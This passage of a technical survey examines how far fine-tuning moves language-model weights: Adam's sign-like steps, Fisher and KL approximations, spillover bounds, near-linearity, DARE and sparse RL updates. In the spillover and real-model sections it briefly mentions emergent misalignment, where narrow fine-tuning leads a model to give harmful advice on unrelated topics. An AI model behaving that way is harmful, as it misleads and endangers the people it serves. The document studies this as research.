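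For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the update $-rUV^\top$ has a spectral norm of $r$ and a Frobenius norm of $64r$. A full sign step has a Frobenius norm of $4{,}096r$ and a spectral norm between $64r$ and $4{,}096r$, depending on the pattern of signs. After $T$ spectral steps of this size, the total change has a spectral norm of at most $rT$, much as $T$ sign steps cover an L-infinity distance of at most $rT$. Equal singular values also make the Frobenius norm high relative to the spectral norm, which fits what Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues measured for Muon.

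These results explain the direction of a single step. The norm in the formula penalizes distance from the current weights, not from the pretrained ones, and even if every step is optimal under some norm, the whole run may not be optimal under that norm.

### When the sign picture fades

After the first step, the ratio of $m$ to $\sqrt{v}$ depends on how much the gradients vary. Balles and Hennig rewrite Adam's step, ignoring $\varepsilon$, as

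$$-r\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(v-m^2)/m^2}}.$$

If $m$ and $v$ are good estimates of the mean gradient and the mean squared gradient, then $v-m^2$ estimates the variance. Adam moves in the direction given by the sign of $m$ and shortens the step where the gradient is noisy. Balles and Hennig also calculate how often one noisy gradient has the correct sign, assuming normally distributed noise, and how much an ideal rule would shorten a sign step in response:

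| Noise (standard deviation ÷ mean gradient) | Chance of correct sign | Ideal factor | Adam's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

When noise dominates, Adam's factor is close to the mean gradient divided by the noise, so the size of the gradient matters again. Adam then resembles gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each weight, lower where the noise is higher. This still doesn't imply a uniform Euclidean penalty, because noise differs between weights. The steps are also larger than the last row suggests. With $\beta_1=0.9$, $m$ averages only the most recent gradients and stays noisy, so a typical step is about $0.23r$ even when the mean gradient is zero.

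*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) tests how much this shortening matters by comparing Adam with two variants built from the same decomposition. Both performed very similarly to Adam, which suggests that Adam's performance comes mostly from the sign and momentum. Similar performance doesn't imply similar distances, though, since shorter steps could reach an equally good model nearby.

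Abuduweili and Liu observed the first-step effect when they trained a translation model from scratch. Many weights moved by exactly the learning rate on the first step, and the steps became smaller afterwards. Warmup, the common practice of starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually, makes the early sign steps small. By the time the learning rate reaches its full value, $m$ and $v$ already contain many gradients. Warmup also reduces the step budget, for example from $10r$ to $5.5r$ over ten steps when the learning rate rises linearly to $r$.

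When gradients fall far below $\varepsilon$, Adam's denominator is nearly constant and the step is approximately $-(r/\varepsilon)\,m$, which is gradient descent with momentum and a very high learning rate. In a model with 7 billion weights, a gradient with an L2 norm of 1 has a typical entry of about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, a thousand times the usual $\varepsilon$. The norm would have to fall to around 0.001 before $\varepsilon$ affected a typical weight, although some weights have much smaller gradients than most.

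Fan and Szepesvári work out how long this change takes in the simpler setting of a linear classifier trained on data it can separate perfectly, using all the data at every step and a gradually falling learning rate. The classifier's margin is its lowest score for the correct answer across the training examples, divided by the norm of its weights. The weights approach the largest margin for the L-infinity norm under sign-like steps, and eventually approach the largest margin for the L2 norm under gradient-like steps.

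Adam's updates become gradient-like long before the classifier reaches a fixed target for the L2 margin. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the step number, the number of steps before this switch is proportional to the square of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-16}$ would therefore delay the switch by a factor of only about four. The number of steps needed to reach the margin target is far larger, growing as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, because the weights are already large at the switch and then move too slowly to change direction quickly.

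These theorems cover linear classification with a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, not language models. But they show that gradient-like steps late in a run don't necessarily undo the effects of the earlier sign-like steps, and a run that stops early may never reach the gradient-like stage.

### Sign steps in fine-tuning

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use sign steps to describe how training on one input changes the output on another. They assume that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output $f$ responds almost linearly and its gradient $\nabla f$ stays nearly fixed. Let $x'$ be the training input, $x$ any other input and $\chi$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on $x'$. One step then changes the output on $x$ by approximately

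$$\text{gradient descent: } -r\chi\,\nabla f(x)^\top\nabla f(x'), \qquad \text{sign descent: } -r\,\mathrm{sign}(\chi)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x')).$$

The product of the two gradients is called a kernel. When signs replace gradients, the size of the error no longer affects the update, so with one example per step a nearly correct answer causes as large an update as a badly wrong one. The effect on other inputs can also be much larger. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient on the training input is (1, 0.001), and the gradient on another input is (0, 1). If the step changes the training output by one unit, gradient descent changes the other output by about 0.001 and sign descent changes it by about 1.

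Malladi and colleagues tested whether sign descent is a reasonable substitute for Adam by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with Adam and with sign descent without momentum. Sign descent scored higher than Adam on all six sentence-pair tasks with 16 training examples per class, and on five of the six with 64. The largest gap was 5.3 percentage points. Results on single-sentence tasks were mixed.

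This supports the claim that sign descent can train the model well, but it is weaker evidence about whether the two methods follow the same path, because ordinary stochastic gradient descent also came within four points of Adam on these tasks. The kernel description consistently fit training on only 8 of the 14 tasks, and Malladi and colleagues cite a concurrent finding that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, for example late in training.

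A more recent result connects sign steps to how long fine-tuning takes. To first order, a sign step lowers the loss by $r\|g\|_1$, because every weight contributes the absolute value of its gradient. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026), the estimated number of Adam steps needed to teach a model a new fact is

$$\hat N=\frac{D}{rA\|g_0\|_1}.$$

Here $D$ is the initial difference between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, $g_0$ is the gradient before the first step, and $A$ is a constant fitted once for all settings. Zhao and Zhu trained models with 110 to 682 million weights on invented biographies, in chronological or shuffled order. They then updated single facts, mostly with low-rank adapters.

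The smallest chronological model took 51 steps to overwrite a fact, compared with 88 for its shuffled counterpart. The chronological model's initial gap was 1.27 times as large, but the L1 norm of its gradient was 2.82 times as large. From these ratios, the law predicts that it would need about 45% as many steps, and it needed 58%. The law is therefore approximate, but it shows why capping the number of steps limits behavior less evenly than it limits weights. Two models trained with the same learning rate and number of steps have about the same limit on L-infinity distance, yet one can learn the new answer much faster.

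### Limits around the starting weights and around zero

Stopping sign descent early gives exactly the same result as a constraint in one simple case, when the loss is quadratic, its axes line up with the weights, and the steps are very small. Each weight then moves a distance $rT$ toward its own optimum, or stops at the optimum if that is closer. The resulting point minimizes the fine-tuning loss among all weight settings within an L-infinity distance of $rT$ from the start.

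The match can fail once weights interact. The gradient for one weight may change sign as others move, so the weight has to retrace part of its path and falls behind the best point within the limit. Momentum, noise and $\varepsilon$ also cause differences. Neither the steepest-descent derivation nor the sign-based kernel gives a penalty that reproduces early-stopped Adam on a general loss. The limit on how far the weights can travel is proved, with the allowance for oversized steps. Treating the result as the best model inside an L-infinity ball is a heuristic.

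Xie and Li prove that AdamW has an implied L-infinity constraint, but it limits the weights' distance from zero, not from their starting values, and it applies at convergence. AdamW adds weight decay, which subtracts $r\lambda\theta$ from the weights at every step, where $r$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. The Adam part of the update changes each weight by at most about $r$ per step, averaged over a long run, and decay balances a change of that size when the weight reaches $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. If full-batch AdamW converges, with $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ and learning rates that never rise but have an infinite sum, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for minimizing the loss subject to $\|\theta\|_\infty\le 1/\lambda$. For a convex loss, that point is the constrained minimum.

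They tested the prediction on a small two-layer language model, using all the training data at each step. The largest weight settled within the predicted limit when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal, and when they were 0.9 and 0.95. It did not with the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, because the learning rate times $\lambda$ was too large compared with $1-\beta_2$. They also expect weights to stay well below the limit when gradients are very noisy.

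The ball is centered on zero, so it doesn't keep the weights near their pretrained values. With $\lambda=0.1$, it allows every weight to take any value between −10 and 10. Decay also acts slowly at fine-tuning learning rates, shrinking a weight by only 0.01% over 100 steps at $r=10^{-5}$. Decaying toward the pretrained weights instead of zero would center the ball on them, as a change of variables shows. But the theorem would still describe where training converges, not where the weights are after 100 steps.

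## How a change in weights becomes a change in outputs

Early stopping and weight penalties limit how far the weights move, but the effect on the outputs also depends on the direction of the move. For a small enough change, the gradients of the outputs at the pretrained weights determine this effect and give simple formulas for both function-space distance and KL.

### The two quadratic forms

For an input $x$, the Jacobian $J_x$ is a matrix with one row per output and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one weight changes. To first order, a weight change $\Delta$ gives

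$$f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+J_x\Delta.$$

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) applies this expansion to one weight matrix at a time. The squared change in the outputs is $|J_x\Delta|^2$, and averaging it over the probe distribution gives the function-space distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_x|J_x\Delta|^2=\Delta^\top G\,\Delta, \qquad G=\mathbb{E}_x[J_x^\top J_x].$$

KL requires one more order of expansion. Let $\ell(\Delta)$ be the log-probability of an output $y$ under the weights $\theta_0+\Delta$. Forward KL is the average of $\ell(0)-\ell(\Delta)$ over outputs drawn from the base model, so

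$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\approx-\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ell]^\top\Delta-\tfrac12\Delta^\top\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\ell]\,\Delta,$$

with the derivatives taken at $\Delta=0$. The first term is zero. The gradient of a log-probability is $\nabla\pi/\pi$, so its average under the base model is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. In the second term, $\nabla^2\ell$ equals $\nabla^2\pi/\pi-\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$, and the first part averages to zero for the same reason. This leaves

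$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\approx\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta, \qquad F=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top\big].$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix. *FAdam* (2024) and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) give versions of this derivation, and *Rethinking Exponential Averaging of the Fisher* (2022) averages the formula over a set of inputs, as here. Because of this averaging, $F$ depends on the probe distribution. Reverse KL has the same approximation, so the direction of the KL doesn't matter for small changes.

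The two matrices are closely related. If $J_x$ contains the gradients of the raw scores behind the probabilities, and $p$ is the base model's vector of probabilities, then

$$F=\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J_x\big].$$

Adding the same amount to every score contributes nothing to this expression, and tokens that the base model considers very unlikely contribute little.

### The same length in two directions

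The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions in weight space. Moving a distance $s$ along one with eigenvalue $\lambda$ produces a KL of about $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$. Suppose two changes both have an L2 length of 0.01, but one follows a direction with eigenvalue 10,000 and the other a direction with eigenvalue 0.01:

$$\tfrac12\times10{,}000\times0.01^2=0.5\text{ nats}, \qquad \tfrac12\times0.01\times0.01^2=0.0000005\text{ nats}.$$

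A change along the steep direction has a million times the effect of an equally long change along the flat one. When a change mixes directions, their contributions add, so even a small component in a steep direction can dominate. If 1% of the squared length lies along the steep direction and the rest along the flat one, the KL divergence is still about 0.005 nats.

A cap on L2 distance limits KL while the approximation holds, because the KL cannot exceed half the largest eigenvalue of $F$ times the squared distance. But the KL reaches that limit only if the weights move in the worst direction, and most directions may have a much smaller effect. With a probe of 1,000 token positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, $F$ can have at most about 50 million nonzero eigenvalues. In a model with 7 billion weights, moving along any of over 99% of the eigenvectors would then have no effect on the probe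 to second order, though it could still affect other text.

### A long move that changes nothing

Suppose a network has two weights and computes $w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)$, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers an L2 distance of $\sqrt{9^2+0.9^2}\approx9.05$ but changes no output, because the tenfold increase in one weight cancels the tenfold decrease in the other. The value and output matrices in a language model's attention layers can be rescaled in the same way, as can the two factors of a low-rank adapter.

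The first-order expansion is badly wrong for this move. At (1, 1), the Jacobian for a positive input $x$ is $(x,x)$, so the predicted change in output is $9x-0.9x=8.1x$. For the much shorter move to (1.01, 1/1.01), the predicted change is about $0.0001x$, which is almost correct.

Rescaling also changes how sensitive the network is to further training. At (10, 0.1) the Jacobian is $(0.1x,10x)$, so raising the second weight by 0.01 changes the output by $0.1x$, ten times as much as it would at (1, 1). Two models with identical outputs can therefore respond very differently to the same change in weights.

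Ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps would never follow the constant-output path from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), because the gradient is always perpendicular to that path. Adam's sign-like steps and weight decay can make the weights drift along it.

### Why fitting a few examples changes other outputs

A developer who fine-tunes on a few examples usually wants other answers to stay the same. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much those other answers must change. The paper defines spillover as half the average squared change in outputs on a chosen evaluation distribution, which is half the function-space distance with the evaluation inputs as the probe.

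Let $J_S$ be the Jacobians of all the fine-tuning examples, stacked into one matrix. With a squared loss, every gradient step is a combination of the rows of the current $J_S$. If the Jacobian stays fixed, the weights can move only within the space spanned by those rows, the fine-tuning tangent space. Tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ measures how strongly movement in this space affects the evaluation outputs, in the direction where the effect is weakest:

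$$\gamma^2=\min_{v}\frac{v^\top G\,v}{\|v\|_2^2},$$

where $v$ ranges over the nonzero vectors in the tangent space and $G$ comes from the evaluation inputs.

The proof is short for a model that is linear in its weights. Let $r$ be the vector of differences between the new targets and the base model's outputs, and let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of $J_S$.

1. To fit the new targets exactly, the weight change must satisfy $J_S\Delta=r$.
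2. $J_S$ stretches no vector by more than a factor of $\sigma$, so $\|\Delta\|_2\ge\|r\|_2/\sigma$.
3. Gradient descent keeps $\Delta$ inside the tangent space, so $\Delta^\top G\Delta\ge\gamma^2\|\Delta\|_2^2$.
4. Spillover is half of $\Delta^\top G\Delta$, so it is at least $\tfrac12(\gamma\|r\|_2/\sigma)^2$.

Awasthi and colleagues omit the factor of one half in their version, which does not affect the general theorem because its constant is unspecified.

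In a nonlinear model, the Jacobian changes as the weights move, which introduces two errors. The weights can leave the original tangent space, and the outputs can differ from the first-order prediction. Both errors grow roughly with the square of $\|r\|_2$, while the main effect grows in proportion to it, so the main effect is larger when the new targets are close enough to the old outputs. The theorem requires a small $r$, a Jacobian that changes at a bounded rate, fine-tuning examples whose gradients are not nearly redundant, and gradient descent with a low enough learning rate. Under these conditions, spillover is at least a constant times $(\gamma\|r\|_2/\sigma)^2$.

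For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and few enough examples, the overlap can be worked out explicitly. It depends on how much the fine-tuning inputs and the evaluation inputs vary along the same directions. If they vary along entirely separate directions, the bound is zero.

### Why a weight penalty need not help

Consider a linear model with two weights. The single fine-tuning input is (1, 0), and its output must rise by 1. Every evaluation input is (0.5, 0.5), and its output should stay the same.

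| Weight change | L2 length | Change on fine-tuning input | Change on evaluation input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), by gradient descent | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0), with L2 penalty of 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.0 | 0 |

The penalty halves the unwanted change, but only by halving the intended change as well. The update with no spillover is the longest of the three, so a penalty on L2 distance discourages it. Finding that update also requires information about the evaluation input, which the fine-tuning loss does not contain.

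Stopping early has the same limitation. An early-stopped run on a linear model stays in the tangent space, and the four-step argument still holds if $r$ is replaced by the change achieved so far. With several examples, stopping early or adding a penalty may improve the ratio of wanted to unwanted change, because both treat steep and flat directions differently. But neither can reduce the spillover below the bound for what the model has learned.

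### Testing the spillover bound

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial problems. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors from one of two populations, and each population was concentrated near its own six-dimensional subspace. They varied how many of the six dimensions the populations shared. After pretraining a model on 5,000 labeled inputs from both populations, they shifted the labels of 8 to 100 inputs from the first population and fine-tuned the model on those. They measured the squared change in its output on 1,000 inputs from the second population, averaged over 40 trials.

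With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in a linear model rose from about 0.0026 when the populations shared no dimensions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a model with one attention layer and a small feedforward network, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. An L2 penalty toward the pretrained weights substantially reduced how far the attention model moved, but spillover remained large when overlap was high.

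They also gave the second population the same mean as the first but a larger variance. Its inputs were then farther from the fine-tuning data, yet spillover increased. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning mostly affects nearby inputs, but it is weaker evidence for the role of overlap. In a linear model, the change in output is proportional to the size of the input, so larger inputs raise spillover even without more overlap.

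The experiments used 50 steps of Adam, while the theorem assumes gradient descent. Adam's updates needn't stay in the tangent space, since the sign of a gradient is generally not a combination of the gradients of the fine-tuning examples. The results suggest that the link between overlap and spillover can also hold under Adam, at least in small models. Awasthi and colleagues offer their theory as a possible explanation for emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehavior, but they did not test it on a language model.

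The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. The overlap is a minimum over directions in the tangent space, so any directions that new examples add can lower it but never raise it. If a single direction has no effect on the model's outputs for the evaluation inputs, the overlap is zero, even if training mostly moves the weights in other directions. A low overlap therefore doesn't guarantee low spillover. Spillover also isn't always harmful, because teaching a model a general rule from a few examples requires changing its outputs on other inputs.

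### Whether fine-tuned language models stay close to linear

These results are most useful if the Jacobian stays nearly constant during fine-tuning, so that the outputs stay close to those of the linearized model, the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says recent evidence suggests that language-model fine-tuning is near-linear, but argues that other aspects of deep learning need a theory beyond linearization. The evidence is mixed, since the kernel description that Malladi and colleagues tested fit only some of their tasks consistently.

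Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, prove that a sufficiently wide transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stays near its linearization when fine-tuned on a regression task by gradient descent. Their bound on the error shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves it. In this regime early stopping again resembles an L2 penalty on the weight change. (They equate the penalty strength with the learning rate times the number of steps, but the usual relation is the reciprocal.)

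The proof assumes that the pretrained weights are very close to the random weights from which pretraining began, at a distance that also shrinks with width. Pretraining must therefore be nearly linear too, which is a demanding assumption for a model that learns most of what it knows in pretraining. The experiments with GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, compare properties of the kernel with performance on several tasks and do not directly measure the linearization error.

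Another approach is to deliberately keep training near the linear regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds an L2 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights and bounds the gap between the fine-tuned and linearized models' outputs. Without the penalty, the paper's upper bound on L2 distance grows in proportion to training time $t$. With a constant penalty of strength $a$, it grows as $(1-e^{-at})/a$ and levels off. The bound on the output gap keeps growing with time even with the penalty, and the theory covers only squared loss, gradient descent and explicitly penalized training.

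They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with low-rank adapters, AdamW and the usual classification loss:

| Task | Penalty strength | L2 distance | Output gap from linearized model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59 |
| | 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.44 |
| | 2 | 0.526 | 1.25 | 79.38 |
| | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67 |
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3 |
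| | 5 | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5 |
| | 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4 |
| | 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap on both tasks but lowered accuracy somewhat. The gap did not shrink steadily as the weights moved less. On the sentiment task, going from the weakest penalty to none increased the L2 distance by more than half, yet reduced the gap. Parameter distance therefore only roughly predicted even the error of the linear approximation.

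Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the most direct measurements for larger models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They computed the matrix of kernel values between 100 inputs before and during fine-tuning, and compared the matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. After ten epochs of full fine-tuning on financial sentiment, the similarity was between 0.985 and 0.998 for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one adapter run, it fell to 0.959 after the first epoch, then recovered to above 0.999. The kernel changed more in size than in direction, and a change in size mainly alters how fast the outputs change.

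These similarities are high, but they don't rule out nonlinear effects. Wang and colleagues prove that training with the changing kernel matches training with the original one, at an adjusted speed, apart from an error term. At a similarity of 0.985, their bound permits an error of up to about 18% of the fastest output change the original kernel could produce. Where the original kernel would change the outputs slowly, an error of that size could exceed the change itself. The 100 inputs also came from the fine-tuning domain, so the result doesn't show that the Jacobian stays constant on unrelated text, where forgetting would occur.

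Whether fine-tuning stays nearly linear also depends on the learning rate. An eight-billion-parameter model kept a similarity above 0.997 for 50 epochs at learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002, but training diverged at 0.02. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that, in a simple class of networks, the scale and balance of the initial weights can also determine whether fine-tuning reuses existing features almost linearly or learns new ones. Near-linearity is therefore worth checking for each model and training recipe.

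### Where the quadratic approximation breaks

Even if the raw scores are exactly linear in the weights, the KL formula is only approximate, because probabilities are not linear in the scores. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the error as third order in the weight change, so it is negligible for a small change but can be very large for a big one.

Return to the three-token model with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and let fine-tuning change them to (0.799, 0.2, 0.001). If the three raw scores are themselves the weights, the Fisher matrix is simply $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$:

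| Change in scores | Quadratic approximation (nats) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full change | 0.999 | 0.368 | 0.101 |
| One tenth of it | 0.0100 | 0.0088 | 0.0077 |

For the full change, the approximation is nearly three times the forward KL and ten times the reverse KL. It cannot match both, since it gives the same value for each direction. When the change is a tenth as large, the approximation is within about 30% of both KLs.

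A developer can test the quadratic formula on a real model by evaluating the model halfway between its pretrained and fine-tuned weights. If the formula holds, the KL at the midpoint is a quarter of the final KL. If the ratio is far from a quarter, the Fisher matrix at the pretrained weights poorly predicts the KL over the whole movement.

The approximation can also miss an effect entirely. At weights (0, 0), the network $w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)$ has a Jacobian of zero, so both quadratic forms predict no change in output, whichever direction the weights move. But moving both weights to 1 changes the output from 0 to $x$ for every positive input $x$.

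### Why the full Fisher matrix is out of reach

A model with 7 billion weights has a Fisher matrix with $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, but at two bytes per entry that half would take about 49 million terabytes. Storing the Jacobian is also impractical, since it would take about 700 terabytes for one token position and a vocabulary of 50,000.

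Measuring the effect of a known weight change doesn't require either matrix. Running both models on the probe and comparing their probabilities gives the KL directly, without a quadratic approximation. The Fisher matrix is useful for identifying, before or during training, which weight changes would be harmful, though researchers have to approximate it to do this.

The approximation of $G$ that takes the least compute keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and ignores interactions between weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a penalty designed to reduce forgetting, uses this approximation. In the two-weight network with weights (1, 1) and input 1, all four entries of $G$ are 1. The weight change (0.01, −0.01) leaves the output the same to first order, while (0.01, 0.01) gives a squared output change of 0.0004. The diagonal approximation gives 0.0002 for both.

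Other approximations keep some of the interactions within a block of weights. *RSAVQ* (2025), a method for compressing language models, mentions diagonal blocks and K-FAC, which represents the block for one layer as a product of two smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact block would have about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while the two K-FAC factors have about 34 million between them. The usual version of K-FAC ignores interactions between layers.

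Estimating even the diagonal requires choosing which outputs to average over. The true Fisher matrix uses outputs drawn from the model. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) avoids this calculation because it takes several backward passes, and instead uses the empirical Fisher matrix, which takes the outputs from the labels in a dataset. The two matrices can differ widely. If a model answering a yes-or-no question gives yes a probability of 0.9, the true Fisher value for the raw score is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, while the empirical value is 0.01 if the label is yes and 0.81 if it is no. If fine-tuning labels contradict the base model's predictions, an empirical Fisher matrix computed from them can therefore greatly overstate how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in its weights.

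## How far the weights of real fine-tuned models have moved

Fine-tuning usually moves a pretrained model's weights by a small fraction of their norm. Researchers have found this in both small text classifiers and much larger models trained to solve math problems. The changes in behavior vary far more in size, from learning to judge grammar to giving harmful advice on topics absent from the fine-tuning data.

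### Early measurements on BERT

In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model with 109 million weights, on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection. Training took 234 to 36,816 steps, depending on the task. They then compared the fine-tuned attention matrices, each 768 by 768, with the pretrained ones.

The L1 distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 across tasks, compared with 17 to 20 between two independent random initializations. On an angular scale where unrelated matrices score 0.5, a right angle, fine-tuning turned the weights by 0.001 to 0.027, or about 0.2 to 5 degrees. The smallest turn requires an L2 movement of at least 0.3% of the pretrained norm, and the largest requires at least 8.5%.

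These L1 values are probably matrix 1-norms, meaning the largest sum of absolute differences in any one column. For two random matrices from the uniform initialization, that sum would be about 20, which matches the reported value. The values can't be sums over a whole matrix, because that total would be about 14,000. If they are 1-norms, weights in the column that moved most changed by about 0.004 on average on the longest task. That task took 157 times as many steps as the shortest one but moved the weights only about 30 times as far.

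Fu, So and Collier (2023), in *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model*, measured the relative change in weights on six similar tasks. The L2 change was between 0.7% and 2.1% of the pretrained norm, and the L1 change was almost the same. The L-infinity change was slightly above 2% on every task. They summarized the movement as about 1% and used this figure to justify a quadratic approximation of the loss.

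They tested that approximation by perturbing the fine-tuned weights at random and comparing the true loss with the approximate one. When each weight moved by at most 1.5%, the gap was no more than 5%. This test is weaker than it looks, because a random perturbation mostly misses the few directions to which the outputs are most sensitive, whereas a gradient points toward directions that change the loss.

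Good solutions also exist much farther from the pretrained weights. Radiya-Dixit and Wang kept those weights fixed and trained a mask that set some of them to zero. Models with between 1% and 40% of their weights removed this way performed nearly as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones, although most were far from the pretrained model in L1 distance. The short distances are therefore a result of how ordinary training proceeds, and not necessarily of what the task requires.

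### Dropping most of the weight differences

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, asked how much of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is needed to preserve performance. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets a random share $p$ of the weight differences to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. After supervised fine-tuning, most differences were no larger than 0.002. DARE could remove 90% of all the weight differences with little loss of performance, and 99% in some of the larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

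DARE usually produces a model that is farther from the base in L2 distance than the original fine-tuned model, with nearly the same performance, so this result doesn't mean that the model could have stayed closer to its base. Dropping 90% of the differences and multiplying the rest by 10 leaves the expected L1 distance unchanged, but increases the L2 distance by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ and the L-infinity distance by a factor of up to 10. Dropping 99% and multiplying the rest by 100 increases the L2 distance by a factor of about 10 and the L-infinity distance by a factor of up to 100.

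DARE works because each output of a layer is a sum over many weights. For an input $x$ and weight differences $\delta_j$, fine-tuning changes that output by $\sum_j\delta_jx_j$. Dropping some differences at random and rescaling the rest preserves this sum on average, and the random errors partly cancel when the sum has many terms. With 4,096 terms of the same size and sign, the typical error is about 5% of the sum when DARE drops 90% of the differences and 16% when it drops 99%. If the terms have mixed signs, the sum is smaller and the relative error is larger.

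Without rescaling, dropping only 30% or 40% of the differences noticeably reduced performance. DARE also failed on models that had undergone further pretraining, in which the differences reached about 0.03. Dropping 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, instead of the differences, made performance collapse. BERT still worked with up to 40% of its weights removed, but in that case training determined which ones to remove.

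Later work found that models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) may lose more accuracy than models trained by supervised fine-tuning when some of their weight changes are removed. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason by each method, using the same learning rate and amount of data. They dropped a random half of the weight changes without rescaling the rest. Average accuracy on six tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9% after RL, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Dropping 10% of the changes slightly improved the supervised model.

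Yuan and colleagues conclude that supervised updates are redundant, while RL updates contain little redundancy. However, dropping half the differences without rescaling also halves the average effect on each layer. The RL model may have lost accuracy because the remaining change was too weak, which rescaling could have corrected. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DARE would fail on RL models.

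### Reinforcement learning and unchanged weights

Another way to describe a weight change is to count the weights that changed at all. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. This suggested that RL modifies only a small part of the network.

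Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count on publicly released models. They found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Some of their comparisons are:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The model from the previous row | RL, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
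| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL, mathematics | 91.7% |

Much of this apparent stillness comes from rounding. Training software often keeps a precise 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master copy, and converts it to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 whenever the model computes an output. Bfloat16 can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Take a weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.000003, the rate that Miahi and Belilovsky used:

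1. Near 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.000061 apart. The closest one to 0.01 is 0.010010, so the weight starts there.
2. One full Adam step raises the master copy by 0.000003, to 0.010013.
3. The conversion to bfloat16 rounds this back to 0.010010, so the model computes its next output with exactly the same weight as before.
4. If further steps push in the same direction, the master copy passes the midpoint between the two neighboring values on the eleventh step. The bfloat16 weight then jumps to 0.010071.

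A higher-precision master copy lets small steps accumulate, though the weight still appears unchanged until their total is large enough to change its rounded value. Without the copy, each of these steps would round back to the starting value and the weight would never move.

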